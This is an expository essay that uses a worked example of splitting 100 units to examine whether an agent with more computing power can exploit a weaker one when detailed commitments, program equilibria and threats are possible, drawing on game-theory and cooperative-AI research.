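# Bargaining between agents of unequal computing power when detailed commitments are possible

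## The question and the concepts it needs

In bargaining, two or more parties try to agree on how to divide something. Each wants a larger share, but all of them lose if they fail to agree. Parties may bargain over wages, prices, lawsuits, treaties or the sharing of computing resources between programs. Every real party, whether a person, a firm or a program, can take only a limited number of reasoning steps before it has to answer, and some can take far more than others. Game theory, the mathematical study of situations like bargaining, usually assumes instead that all parties reason perfectly.

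When the parties can bind themselves in advance to detailed policies, such as "I will accept half, unless your program would settle for less", the agent with more computing power can examine the other more closely before it picks a policy. It can also write terms whose consequences the other cannot work out in time. Does it follow that it can always find a proposal that exploits the other agent?

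In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) poses a closely related question as an open problem: how should agents of asymmetric capabilities conduct open-source interactions? In an open-source interaction, each agent can read the other's program before it acts. Game theorists analyse this setting using program equilibrium. Clifton's example pairs a model-free agent, which learns from experience how much reward its actions tend to bring, with an agent that has an accurate model of the world and can simulate the results of its actions.

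The question would have little practical importance between human negotiators, since nobody can open their own mind for inspection or rewrite it to a specification. Clifton expected machine intelligence to change how credibly agents can commit, how freely they can modify themselves or build successors, and how well they can model one another. On credibility, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of research problems from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that an AI system may be able to show others some of its code or its chain of thought (the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers). Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe organisations whose agents increasingly deal with the agents of partners, customers and suppliers, and sometimes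 with unknown ones on the open internet. Two agents that meet in this way may run on models of unequal capability or have different amounts of time to think, and experiments with language models have begun to measure how much such gaps affect the outcome of a negotiation.

### A bargain over 100

Two agents, Alice and Bob, can divide 100 units of something they both value. If they agree on a division, each receives the agreed share. If they do not, each receives a no-deal payoff of 20. Alice is the stronger agent, meaning she can compute more, and Bob is the weaker.

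Without a deal the two hold 40 units between them, so an agreement creates another 60. Any division that gives Bob more than 20 and less than 80 leaves both better off than no deal. Sharing the extra 60 evenly gives each 50. Both agents have the same no-deal payoff and the same possible gains, so if Alice regularly gets more than Bob, the difference comes from how they bargain.

### What it means to compute less

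A computational bound is a limit on an agent's computing time, its memory or the depth of its reasoning about others. Benthall and Chuang (2018), in *Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks*, built a small game that isolates the limit on time. A random process picks a length and tosses a fair coin that many times to produce a string of zeros and ones. Each of two players must write, in advance, a program that takes the string and guesses how many ones it contains. If both guesses are right, the players share a prize. If only one is right, that player takes the whole prize, and if both are wrong, neither player gets anything.

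Suppose the two players are Alice and Bob. Alice may write any program whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the string, which is enough time to read every digit and count, so she is always right. Bob's program must finish within a fixed number of steps however long the string is, so it cannot read all of a long string and he has to guess. If the string has 100 digits and Bob's program answers 50, the most likely count, without reading any of them, he will be right about 8 percent of the time. He shares the prize with Alice when he is right, so on average he collects about 4 percent of it and she collects 96 percent. He would have collected half with a program that counts.

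This advantage is limited. Benthall and Chuang observe that if both players could write programs that count, any remaining difference in their computing power would have no effect. Even if Alice owned a data centre, she could do no better than count correctly. Extra computation helps only when the task is too hard for the weaker agent, and many bargains may not be that hard.

In Benthall and Chuang's other game, both players can see all the information but must work out how to use it. They play a symmetric zero-sum game with a randomly drawn table of payoffs, so one player's gain is the other's loss and neither position has an advantage. Alice has enough time to compute an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees her an average of at least zero whatever Bob does. Bob has too little time to find a good reply for every possible table. He therefore errs and loses on average on some tables and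 can at best break even on the rest, so the game as a whole favours Alice. The proof shows that her advantage is greater than zero but does not establish its size, and Benthall and Chuang concede that the limits they place on the players are contrived. Bob also cannot decline to play either game, which is an important difference from bargaining, where he can refuse a deal.

A model can limit computing time gradually instead of with a hard cut-off. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009), payoffs shrink as a player goes on computing, and they shrink more slowly for a player with more computing power. In one such game, if one player always has more power than the other, there are equilibria in which that player wins. This doesn't guarantee that the stronger player wins, because a game can have several equilibria and the players may end up in a different one.

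Memory limits matter when agents deal with each other repeatedly. If Alice short-changes Bob in every thousandth transaction and Bob can store only the last ten, he will never see the pattern, however fast he computes. Depth of reasoning is the number of layers of "what does she think that I think" an agent can work through. At the shallowest level, Bob asks what Alice will offer. One level up, Alice asks what Bob expects her to offer and which offers he would turn down on that basis. Clifton cites experiments in which people tended to assume that their counterparts reasoned less deeply than they themselves did. If Bob makes the same assumption, he will underestimate Alice, although Clifton adds that people may stop making it when they face computers they believe to be highly intelligent.

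An agent with less computing power may also know less than the other side, even when both hold the same document. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) illustrates this with an encrypted message that fixes a single bit, a zero or a one. An unbounded player can work out the bit from the message, because only one value fits the encrypted text, but a computationally bounded player learns nothing about it. The same paper notes that when players are bounded, a best response may not exist. In some games, then, Bob can't be judged against the best he could have done within his limits, because there is no best.

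### Commitments, coarse and fine-grained

A commitment is a binding restriction on an agent's own later behaviour that the other side can verify. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which an agent restricts itself to a subset of its possible actions. For example, Bob might commit to rejecting any offer below 50. If Alice can verify this, offering him 40 no longer makes sense.

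The content of a conditional commitment depends on what the other side does or has committed to. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI that will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if its counterpart has committed to that same strategy. (In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.) Because each side's commitment can refer to the other's, the range of possible conditional commitments is recursive and potentially infinite.

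A conditional commitment is fine-grained to the extent that it distinguishes many detailed circumstances, including features of the other agent's program. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni 2026) gives a deliberately simple example. Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept her demands as long as she stuck to them. Otherwise she insists on at least half, and fights if they disagree. An agent can benefit from the first condition only if it has enough computing power to carry out the proof.

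Some arithmetic on the bargain over 100 shows what the extra detail is worth. Suppose that Alice faces many different Bobs, that a fraction s of them would settle for 25, and that the others accept 50 but nothing less. If she makes one coarse commitment and demands 75 from everybody, she gets 75 from the soft ones and the no-deal payoff of 20 from the rest:

75s + 20(1 − s) = 20 + 55s

Asking everybody for 50 would have brought her 50, so the hard line pays only if s exceeds 6/11, or about 55 percent. Now let her commit to demand 75 from exactly those programs that would give in, and 50 from all others. She gets

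75s + 50(1 − s) = 50 + 25s

which beats 50 as soon as there is a single soft Bob in the population. The coarse demand costs her deals with tough opponents, and that cost protects the soft ones. A commitment that can tell the two apart removes the protection.

This is demanding because Alice has to sort the Bobs correctly, and the Bobs have to be able to verify a policy that depends on the details of their own code. DiGiovanni's model leaves open whether agents can modify themselves in a fine-grained way or check each other's source code. An AI could take a coarser approach and hand the negotiation to a subagent that has to follow instructions others can audit. Choosing the right commitment can also be hard. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) studies irrevocable commitments that can depend on the content of other agents' commitments, as self-executing "smart contracts"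 allow. Computing the equilibria of games with such commitments is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it may need an impractical amount of time. But an efficient algorithm exists for two agents who can see every earlier move. Alice and Bob may therefore both be able to fully analyse a bargain between just the two of them, in which case Alice's extra computing power would go unused, as it did in the counting game.

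### Absolute and relative exploitation

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a deal that gives her 75 and him 25, which is 5 more than Bob would get without a deal. Suppose also that an agent as capable as Alice would have gotten 50 in Bob's place. Then Bob gets 25 less because he is weaker. This is relative exploitation, in which the weaker agent gains from the deal, but less than an agent as capable as the stronger one would have gained in its place.

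Now suppose that Alice sends a long contract instead. In the time he has, Bob estimates that it is worth 60 to him, but he misses an interaction between clauses that makes it worth only 5. He signs and ends up 15 units below his no-deal payoff. This is absolute exploitation, which means that the weaker agent ends up worse off than if the other had made no proposal or commitment. Both comparisons use the average value of a deal, so they exclude luck. If Bob knowingly accepts a fair coin toss for the whole 100 and loses, he was unlucky, but the deal was worth 50 to him when he accepted it.

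Moral philosophers make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation separates harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off than before, from exploitation that benefits both parties. But the philosophical debate is largely about unfairness, whereas the two definitions above only compare payoffs.

Absolute exploitation is easier to detect, since the number 20 is part of the description of the bargain. Detecting relative exploitation requires knowing what Bob would have obtained with as much computing power as Alice, and that depends on the rules. If the rules give Alice a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, textbook theory predicts that she will offer barely more than 20 even to an opponent who computes as much as she does, and that this opponent will accept. Under those rules, Bob gets 25 because Alice makes the offer, not because he lacks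 computing power. Clifton notes that real people often refuse such lopsided splits, so what an equal would have obtained is partly an empirical question. Attributing a poor deal to a gap in computing power therefore requires running the same bargain between equals.

### Offers and threats

So far Alice has only made offers, and Bob could always fall back on 20. A threat is a commitment to lower the other side's no-deal payoff unless it complies. Suppose Alice commits to sabotage that will cut Bob's no-deal payoff from 20 to 0 unless he accepts a share of 10. Bob then gets 10 if he accepts and 0 if he refuses, both less than the 20 he would have had if Alice had left him alone. The threat therefore produces absolute exploitation even though Bob fully understands it and it contains no hidden clause.

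The philosopher Robert Nozick's account, summarised in *Coercive Wage Offers*, distinguishes threats from offers by whether the proposed consequences are worse for the recipient than the "normal and expected course of events". In the bargain over 100, this baseline is the 20. The baseline can be less clear in real cases. Suppose half of Bob's 20 comes from a service Alice has always supplied for free, and she says she will stop unless he accepts 25. Whether she is threatening him or declining to give him more depends on whether he was entitled to count on the service.

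A threat changes an agent's security level, which is the highest payoff the agent can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Formally, Bob's security level is the maximum, over his strategies, of his minimum payoff over Alice's strategies. If Alice can only make offers, Bob can guarantee himself 20 by refusing them, so his security level is 20. It falls to 0 if she can also sabotage him.

Refusing to give in can still deter threats, because carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off. In Clifton's numerical example, the target loses 5 by giving in and 10 by holding out, while the threatener gains 5 if the target gives in and loses 2 if the target holds out. If Alice were certain that Bob would hold out, she would do better not to threaten him. This helps Bob only if she really is certain, and becomes so before she commits herself to the threat.

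### What "always" could mean

The claim that a stronger agent can always exploit a weaker one is ambiguous. If it is about every weaker agent, it means that for each possible Bob, however he makes his decisions, there is some proposal that he will accept and that leaves him with less than 20. A Bob who refuses every proposal is a counterexample. He needs almost no computing power and always ends with 20, so no proposal can exploit him.

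The claim that stronger agents exploit weaker ones in every bargain fails for a different reason. When an offer simply divides 100 units, with no complicated clauses, a Bob who can compare two numbers will never accept less than 20. Alice may still talk him down to 25, but she cannot achieve absolute exploitation through an offer. A weaker claim is that stronger agents exploit weaker ones on average, over the mix of agents and bargains that actually occurs. Neither a counterexample nor a proof about a single game can settle that claim.

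Refusing everything protects Bob from bad offers, but it leaves him with 20 in every bargain where an equal would have received 50, and if Alice can make threats, it does not guarantee him even the 20. Accepting everything is no better, because if Alice knows that Bob signs whatever he receives, she will send him a contract that gives her 95 and leaves him 5.

The interesting policies lie in between, and for them the live question is how much safety costs in lost deals. Take a Bob who signs only what he can check. Suppose that honest contracts are worth 50 to him and that 70 percent of them are simple enough for him to verify. He averages

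0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41

against 50 for an agent that could check them all. His safety costs him 9 units per bargain, less than a third of what blanket refusal costs. If he could verify only 10 percent of honest contracts he would average 23, and his caution would be nearly as expensive as refusing everything.

Agents with equal computing power also miss agreements when they are unsure of each other's position. As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains, an agent that does not know what the other will accept has to weigh a more favourable demand against a higher risk of refusal, and sometimes the two sides make incompatible demands. Only the losses Bob suffers beyond these count as the result of keeping himself safe.

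Alice also loses each time Bob turns down an honest contract because he cannot check it, since she gets 20 instead of 50. If she knows why he refused, the 30 units she would gain give her a reason to redraft the contract in terms he can follow. If she can do so, the deal goes through and neither of them loses anything from his caution. The loss remains only when the gains themselves depend on terms too complex for Bob to verify.

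## How commitments change the terms of a bargain

### Fixed demands

The simplest commitment in bargaining is a demand that its maker can no longer lower. Suppose Alice binds herself to take 79 of the 100 units or nothing, and Bob learns of this before he has committed to anything. He can have 21 by agreeing or 20 by refusing, so if he cares only about his payoff, he agrees. Alice has gained by giving up her freedom to settle for less. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), and his later note *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* quotes his own formulation that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

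None of this takes much computation. Bob could bind himself to 79 just as easily, and if he did so first, Alice would get 21. The outcome depends on who commits first and whether the other side finds out in time. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns what the other has done, which is how a commitment race starts.

If neither agent can see the other's demand in time to respond, they are playing the Nash demand game. If the shares they demand add up to 100 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get their no-deal payoff of 20. If Alice demands 65 and Bob demands 35, neither agent can gain by changing only its own demand, so the pair of demands is a Nash equilibrium. Asking for more would prevent a deal and leave the agent with 20, and asking for less would get it less. Every other split of the 100 that gives each agent at least 20 is also an equilibrium,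 including 50/50 and 79/21. There are also equilibria without a deal, such as when both demand 90. Either agent could then secure a deal only by cutting its own demand to 10 or less, which is worse than the no-deal payoff of 20.

### Demands that clash

People and firms can often back out of a commitment by accepting a penalty. The economist Vincent Crawford built this into a bargaining model in 1982. Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each privately learns its penalty for backing down, then stands firm or concedes. According to Dutta's summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that disagreement can occur, and that if a high penalty is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

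This looks backwards at first, since commitments that rarely hold ought to be fairly harmless. A simplified version of the bargain over 100 shows why they aren't. Suppose each agent can try to bind itself to a demand of 70, and that each attempt takes hold with probability q, independently of the other. An agent whose attempt fails can still accept 30 from one whose attempt succeeded. If nobody ends up bound, they split evenly. Now suppose Bob makes an attempt. Making one of her own changes Alice's result only when hers takes hold. She then gets 20 instead of 30 if Bob's has also taken hold, and 70 instead of 50 if it has not. Trying is worthwhile if

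20(1 − q) > 10q, which means q < 2/3

If Bob does not try, trying is worthwhile for Alice at any q. So when q is below two thirds, both agents try, whatever each expects the other to do. Unreliable commitments cause conflict because the risk of a clash is low enough for each agent to accept. At q = 1/2, they fail to reach a deal a quarter of the time, and each averages 42.5 instead of the 50 each would have had if neither had tried. When q is above two thirds, a clash is likely enough that one agent prefers not to try if the other does, and the deal goes through at 70/30.

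In the simplified version, both agents can see which attempts at commitment have succeeded. In Crawford's model, each agent knows only what it would itself lose by backing down, so an agent that could bear that loss may still hold out in the hope that the other will back down.

Whether Bob backs down also depends on how much Alice demands. If backing down costs him c, he will concede to a demand of x only if 100 − x − c is more than 20. Against a demand of 55, he concedes unless his cost is at least 25. Against a demand of 75, a cost of 5 is enough to stop him from conceding. The cost of backing down therefore strengthens Bob's position, and Alice makes his commitment firmer by asking for more. Extra computing power would help her here only if it let her estimate his cost more accurately.

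### Threats

A commitment can also change what happens if there is no deal. Suppose that after a failed negotiation Alice can sabotage Bob, which leaves him with 5 and lowers her own payoff from 20 to 10. If she has made no commitment, Bob can ignore threats of sabotage, because once he has refused her terms she does better by not carrying them out. But suppose she commits, in a way Bob can verify, to sabotage him unless he accepts 6. If Bob maximises his payoff, he accepts, because 6 is more than 5. Alice then gets 94 without having to carry out the sabotage. That is 15 more than her fixed demand brought her, and Bob gets 14 less than his original no-deal payoff.

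She does pay if she has misjudged him. If Bob gives in with probability p, she averages

94p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 84p

If she would otherwise have got an even split, the threat is worth making if p exceeds 40/84, or about 48 percent. If she could have got 79 from a fixed demand, p has to exceed 69/84, or about 82 percent. Her ability to examine Bob's program may well matter, because it affects how accurately she can estimate p.

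*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* describes a game in which one agent decides whether to give a coin to another, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the first agent keeps the coin because the second would not start a nuclear war over it. If the second agent can irrevocably commit to triggering annihilation unless it receives the coin, the first agent hands it over.

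The same paper shows how one commitment can target another. An incoming British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. An order to retaliate should deter an attack. But if the enemy has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letters order retaliation, and its spies are certain to read them, an order to retaliate will provoke an attack instead. In the bargain over 100, Bob might protect himself by committing never to give in to threats. If Alice moves first, she can try to commit to sabotaging Bob if he does this.

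### Programs that read each other

Commitments that refer to each other can be impossible to satisfy together. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) describes two shops that each advertise televisions at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player commits to copying the other's move and the other commits to playing the opposite of the first player's move, no outcome satisfies both commitments.

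Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by letting a commitment depend only on the other side's commitment, not on the final action. For example, a shop could post a price and a rule for responding to its competitor's posted price. If both shops post $500 and both rules undercut the competitor's posted price by $50, both sell at $450, with no further undercutting.

Computer programs are well suited to conditional commitments because a program can read another program as text. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used this to obtain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Alice and Bob each submit a program to play for them, and both choose one that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match,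 so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Bob submitted any other program, Alice's would defect and Bob would get at most 1. The same is true for Alice, so neither gains by switching and the two programs form a program equilibrium.

The same construction works for the bargain over 100. Suppose both agents submit a program that demands 65 when it runs for Alice and 35 when it runs for Bob, as long as the two texts match. If they don't match, it demands all 100, which holds the other side to 20. The choice of 65 was arbitrary. Tennenholtz proved more generally that program equilibria can produce any outcome the players could reach with independently chosen strategies, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it to. Results of this kind are known as folk theorems.

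This adds little to the bargain without sabotage, since the Nash demand game already had all of those equilibria. It adds much more when Alice can sabotage Bob, because her program can use sabotage as its punishment. The threat is credible even though sabotage would lower Alice's own payoff, because the program acts automatically. The lowest payoff she can hold Bob to drops from 20 to 5. If Bob can't sabotage Alice, every division that gives him between 5 and 80 is now an equilibrium.

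Kalai and colleagues went further for games with two players. In one of their examples, two firms decide whether to enter a market. If both enter, each gets 1. A firm that enters alone gets 10 while the other gets nothing, and if neither enters, both get nothing. When each firm's program enters with probability p, independently of the other, a firm averages

10p(1 − p) + p² = 10p − 9p²

which is never more than about 2.8. The firms could average 5 each if they tossed a coin to decide which of them enters, but neither may trust the other's coin. Kalai and colleagues have each firm submit a random number between 0 and 1 along with its plan. The devices add the two numbers and drop the whole part, and the result decides who enters. As long as one firm picks its number at random, the other cannot bias the result. If a firm submits a different plan, the other's device punishes it by entering.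 With such devices, two players can reach any average of the game's outcomes that gives each its minimum, and each player remains free to make no commitment at all.

These results assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends them to players with private information. In its example, two countries dispute a territory, and the first does not know how strong the second's army is. An inspection would reveal the army's strength, but it would also reveal a weak point that the first country could attack, so the second refuses and the two may go to war. The solution is a commitment to disclose the information only if the other country's commitment has an agreed form. That form also binds the other country to the agreed outcome. The second country can then prove its strength without exposing itself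 to attack, and the two can divide the territory peacefully.

Detailed commitments make almost every division possible, but these theorems do not determine which one the agents reach. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction needs substantial coordination for the players to get more than their minimum. Suppose Alice submits the program for 65/35 while Bob submits the one for 50/50. Because the programs do not match, each punishes the other and both agents end up with 20. Both would have received more if they had both used either program. Something else has to settle which program they use, perhaps a convention or the order in which they commit. Alice's computing power does not help her in these constructions, because comparing two texts takes very little computation.

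### Cooperation between programs that differ

Relying on identical text is fragile because, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, adding an irrelevant comment to one of the two programs makes both defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, also consider Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle, and study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing texts. People usually condition on something looser than an exact match. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else, which produces cooperation even though no two lawyers are identical.

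Critch's program FairBot reads its opponent's code and searches for a mathematical proof, at most k characters long, that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that is going to defect, so no opponent can exploit it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. One might expect them to defect, because each seems to be waiting for the other, and so both searches would run out. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell report putting an equivalent question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, of whom about 95 percent predicted defection.

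The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a statement p has a proof, then p is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove p itself. Here p is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. FairBots are designed so that a proof of p would make both of them cooperate, and the system can prove this about them, so p has a proof.

The original theorem allows proofs of any length, so it can't be used for a program that has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version with a length limit. His proof constructs a sentence that amounts to "if the programs can verify this sentence, they will cooperate". Suppose the programs could verify it. They could then also verify that they had done so and conclude that both will cooperate, and that conclusion would make them cooperate. Verifying the sentence would therefore lead to cooperation, which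 makes the sentence true. This argument can be written as a formal proof, and Critch showed that the proof grows slowly enough with k to fit within the limit once k is large enough. The programs then find it and cooperate.

This is the first case in which the amount of computation itself matters. Critch's theorem covers pairs of different programs with different limits, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and considers longer proofs when the other's code is longer. If both limits exceed a certain threshold, both programs cooperate. Even if Alice can search through proofs a million times as long as Bob's, both get 2 as long as Bob's limit is above the threshold. If his limit is far below it, his FairBot finds no proof and defects. Since Bob defects, Alice's program finds no proof that he will cooperate, so it defects too. Both then get 1 instead of 2,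 so Alice loses as much as Bob does from his low limit.

The effect of a short proof limit depends on the agent's default action. Critch and colleagues also study a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it cannot complete even the simple proof that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. A weak Bob who cooperates by default can therefore be exploited by even this simple opponent, but he is safe if he defects by default, however little he can compute.

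More computation can also leave both sides worse off. Two copies of the trusting program with very short limits prove nothing, so they cooperate and get 2 each. With large limits, the same circular reasoning that makes FairBots cooperate lets them prove that both will defect, so they defect and get 1 each.

Searching for proofs takes a lot of computation. The simplest version of the search tries every string in alphabetical order, so its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that the search ends almost at once if the first string it tries is the right proof. A stronger agent could therefore find the proof and give it to the weaker agent, which would only have to check it.

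In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and there is only one way to cooperate. In the bargain over 100, however, cooperating could mean accepting 50 or accepting 25. Alice's program might search for a proof that Bob will accept 25, while Bob's searches for a proof that Alice will accept 50. They cannot use Löb's theorem to reconcile these terms.

### How hard it is to find the best commitment

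Commitments make many outcomes possible, and whether an agent that can search through more of them comes out ahead depends partly on how hard the search is. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) develops the model behind the absolute commitments in the coin and submarine examples. It represents a game as a tree of possible moves, and a smart contract as a cut that removes some of its owner's later moves from the tree. The agents deploy their contracts in a fixed order, and an earlier contract can respond to the content of later ones. Going first is never a disadvantage, because an agent with nothing useful to commit to can deploy an empty contract.

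Even a small bargain allows an enormous number of contracts. Suppose Alice can offer Bob any whole number of units from 0 to 100. He accepts or refuses, and if he refuses, she decides whether to sabotage him. A complete contract for the sabotage must specify, for each of the 101 possible offers, whether she sabotages him if he refuses it. There are 2^101 such contracts, or about 2.5 × 10^30, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

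Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give an algorithm that works backwards from the end of the game and records which outcomes the first agent to commit can force. She can force an outcome if she can threaten Bob with another that he likes less. In this game she can threaten him with an outcome that gives him 5, so she can force any agreement that gives him more than 5. The best of these for her, in whole units, is 94 for herself and 6 for Bob. The running time grows with the number of positions in the game multiplied by the number of endings, which is about 150,000 here, so a phone can run the algorithm in a moment.

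Bob can therefore do the calculation as easily as Alice, and he can use it if he commits first. He would commit to refusing anything below 79, whatever she commits to afterwards. Sabotage would then only cost her money, so her best reply would be to give him the 79. In this game, the order of commitment matters far more than computing power, even though only Alice can threaten sabotage.

Some other situations are much harder. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method efficiently solves all cases of such a problem, and the time known methods take can grow exponentially with its size.

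*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who can commit to both a strategy and payments that depend on the outcome. In the paper's example, the leader chooses between Top and Bottom, and the follower chooses between Left, Middle and Right.

| Follower's choice | If the leader plays Top | If the leader plays Bottom |
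|---|---|---|
| Left | she gets −1, he gets 0 | she gets 2, he gets 0 |
| Middle | she gets −1, he gets −2 | she gets 0, he gets 2 |
| Right | she gets −1, he gets 0 | she gets 0, he gets 1 |

Without commitments, the leader plays Bottom, because it is better for her whatever the follower does. He replies with Middle, so she gets 0 and he gets 2. Now suppose she commits to playing Top a third of the time and Bottom two thirds of the time, and to paying him 1 whenever the outcome is Bottom and Left. All three of his choices are now worth 2/3 to him on average. A slightly larger payment would make him strictly prefer Left, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that he chooses it anyway when he is indifferent. The leader then averages

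(1/3)(−1) + (2/3)(2 − 1) = 1/3

The follower's payoff has fallen from 2 to 2/3, even though he is the one receiving money and understands the commitment perfectly. The result has the form of absolute exploitation. Such a commitment is easy to find in a game with two players. For each of the follower's choices, the leader solves one linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find the best commitment that makes him choose it. She then picks the best of these commitments.

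The table below compares some of the easy and hard cases.

| Problem | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two contracts in a fixed order, every move visible | Efficient algorithm | Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach |
| One contract, some moves hidden | NP-complete (NP-hard, but solutions are quick to check) | Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach |
| Any number of contracts, every move visible | PSPACE-hard | Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach |
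| Strategy and payments, one follower with known preferences | Efficient algorithm | Sauerberg and Oesterheld |
| Strategy and payments, one follower with private preferences | NP-hard | Sauerberg and Oesterheld |
| Strategy and payments, several followers who move at the same time | NP-hard | Sauerberg and Oesterheld |

The hard cases are hard for Alice as well as Bob, so they do not measure her advantage. If each extra yes-or-no question doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster than Bob's can handle only about ten more questions in the same time. Alice may finish the search in a bargain with 35 such questions while Bob does not, but with 200 questions neither comes close to finishing. The results also concern the worst cases of a problem as it grows, and a particular bargain may have a structure that makes it simple.

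Computational hardness does not protect Bob either, because Alice can gain from a commitment that is not the best possible, and an ordinary threat is easy to find. The hardness results concern exact solutions, so they leave open how much she could get from a merely good commitment.

Checking a contract is sometimes much easier than finding it. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach note that, with a single contract, verifying what it achieves takes time proportional to the size of the game, even when finding the best contract is NP-complete. Bob may therefore be able to calculate exactly what Alice's contract would give him, although he could never have found it himself. This lets him turn down an offer that leaves him below 20, but it does not protect him from relative exploitation or threats. Checking can also become hard when further contracts respond to the first one.

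Bob has the most to gain when his preferences are private. Designing a commitment for a single follower is easy for Alice if she knows what he wants, but it becomes NP-hard when she has to design one commitment for many possible Bobs. If she can read his preferences from his source code, the problem is easy again.

### Bargaining without an assumed equilibrium

All of these models fix in advance who can commit, in what order and to what. DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining lets the agents decide most of this themselves. It divides an interaction into two phases. The first ends as soon as each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. In the second, the programs bargain. They report their demands and what each would do if the talks failed, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. They then either settle on compatible demands or lock in incompatible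 ones, in which case the talks fail and they do what they reported.

At any time in the earlier phase, an agent can do three things. It can commit to restrictions on the program it will use, possibly in stages. For example, it could hand its remaining decisions to a successor that follows particular principles, and choose the exact program later. It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other agent's commitments. It can also prepare by thinking further or developing new ways to make commitments.

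An agent that needs more time to prepare a commitment can benefit from blocking news of the other side's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet make it verifiable. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand, but he has reason to do so only if he expects it to influence her. If she shows him that she will not learn of his commitment until hers is ready, he has less reason to make it. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because Bob may be trying the same thing. Extra computing power can shorten Alice's preparation or improve her program, but Bob can still commit to something simple while she prepares.

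The model makes some strong assumptions: only two agents interact at a time, every commitment is fully credible, and neither agent has private information. It also leaves out the choices of the agents' developers. DiGiovanni does not expect more realistic assumptions about credibility and private information to change which interventions against conflict look most promising. DiGiovanni names safe Pareto improvements as one such intervention. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off.

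Several standard assumptions are gone, however. The agents need not maximise expected payoff or commit at the same time, and their capabilities can change along the way. DiGiovanni regards one further omission as especially important, which is that the agents need not play a Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best reply to what the other actually does. Agents that commit before they know enough about each other may have no such luck. Suppose Alice and Bob each believe there is a 60 percent chance that the other will give way to a demand of 75. Each expects

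0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 20 = 53

from making the demand, which is better than an even split, so both lock it in and both end up with 20. Each made a reasonable choice given what it believed, and more computation would have helped only if it had corrected one of those beliefs before the commitments became final.

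## How a weaker agent can gain by not looking ahead

Suppose that in the bargain over 100, Bob's program is one line long. It accepts any division that gives him at least 70 and refuses all others, without predicting what Alice will do. Alice can read the program and works out that she will get 30 if she offers him 70, but only 20 if she offers less, so she offers him 70.

Any fixed demand works like this, but a very simple program is unusually good at making one. If Alice commits first to taking 70, a Bob who understands her commitment will accept 30. The one-line program cannot take her commitment into account, so committing to 70 only reduces her own payoff to 20. If she knows this, she has no reason to do it.

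Whoever wrote the program still needed some judgement, because if it had demanded 85, Alice would have preferred her no-deal payoff. If the program meets another of the same kind, both get 20.

### The tyranny of the weak

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, studied this advantage in games that two players repeat forever. One player, Alice, can use any strategy. The other, Bob, has to use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and Alice's reply determines the next state. The automaton also has to be connected, which means that Alice can steer it from any state to any other.

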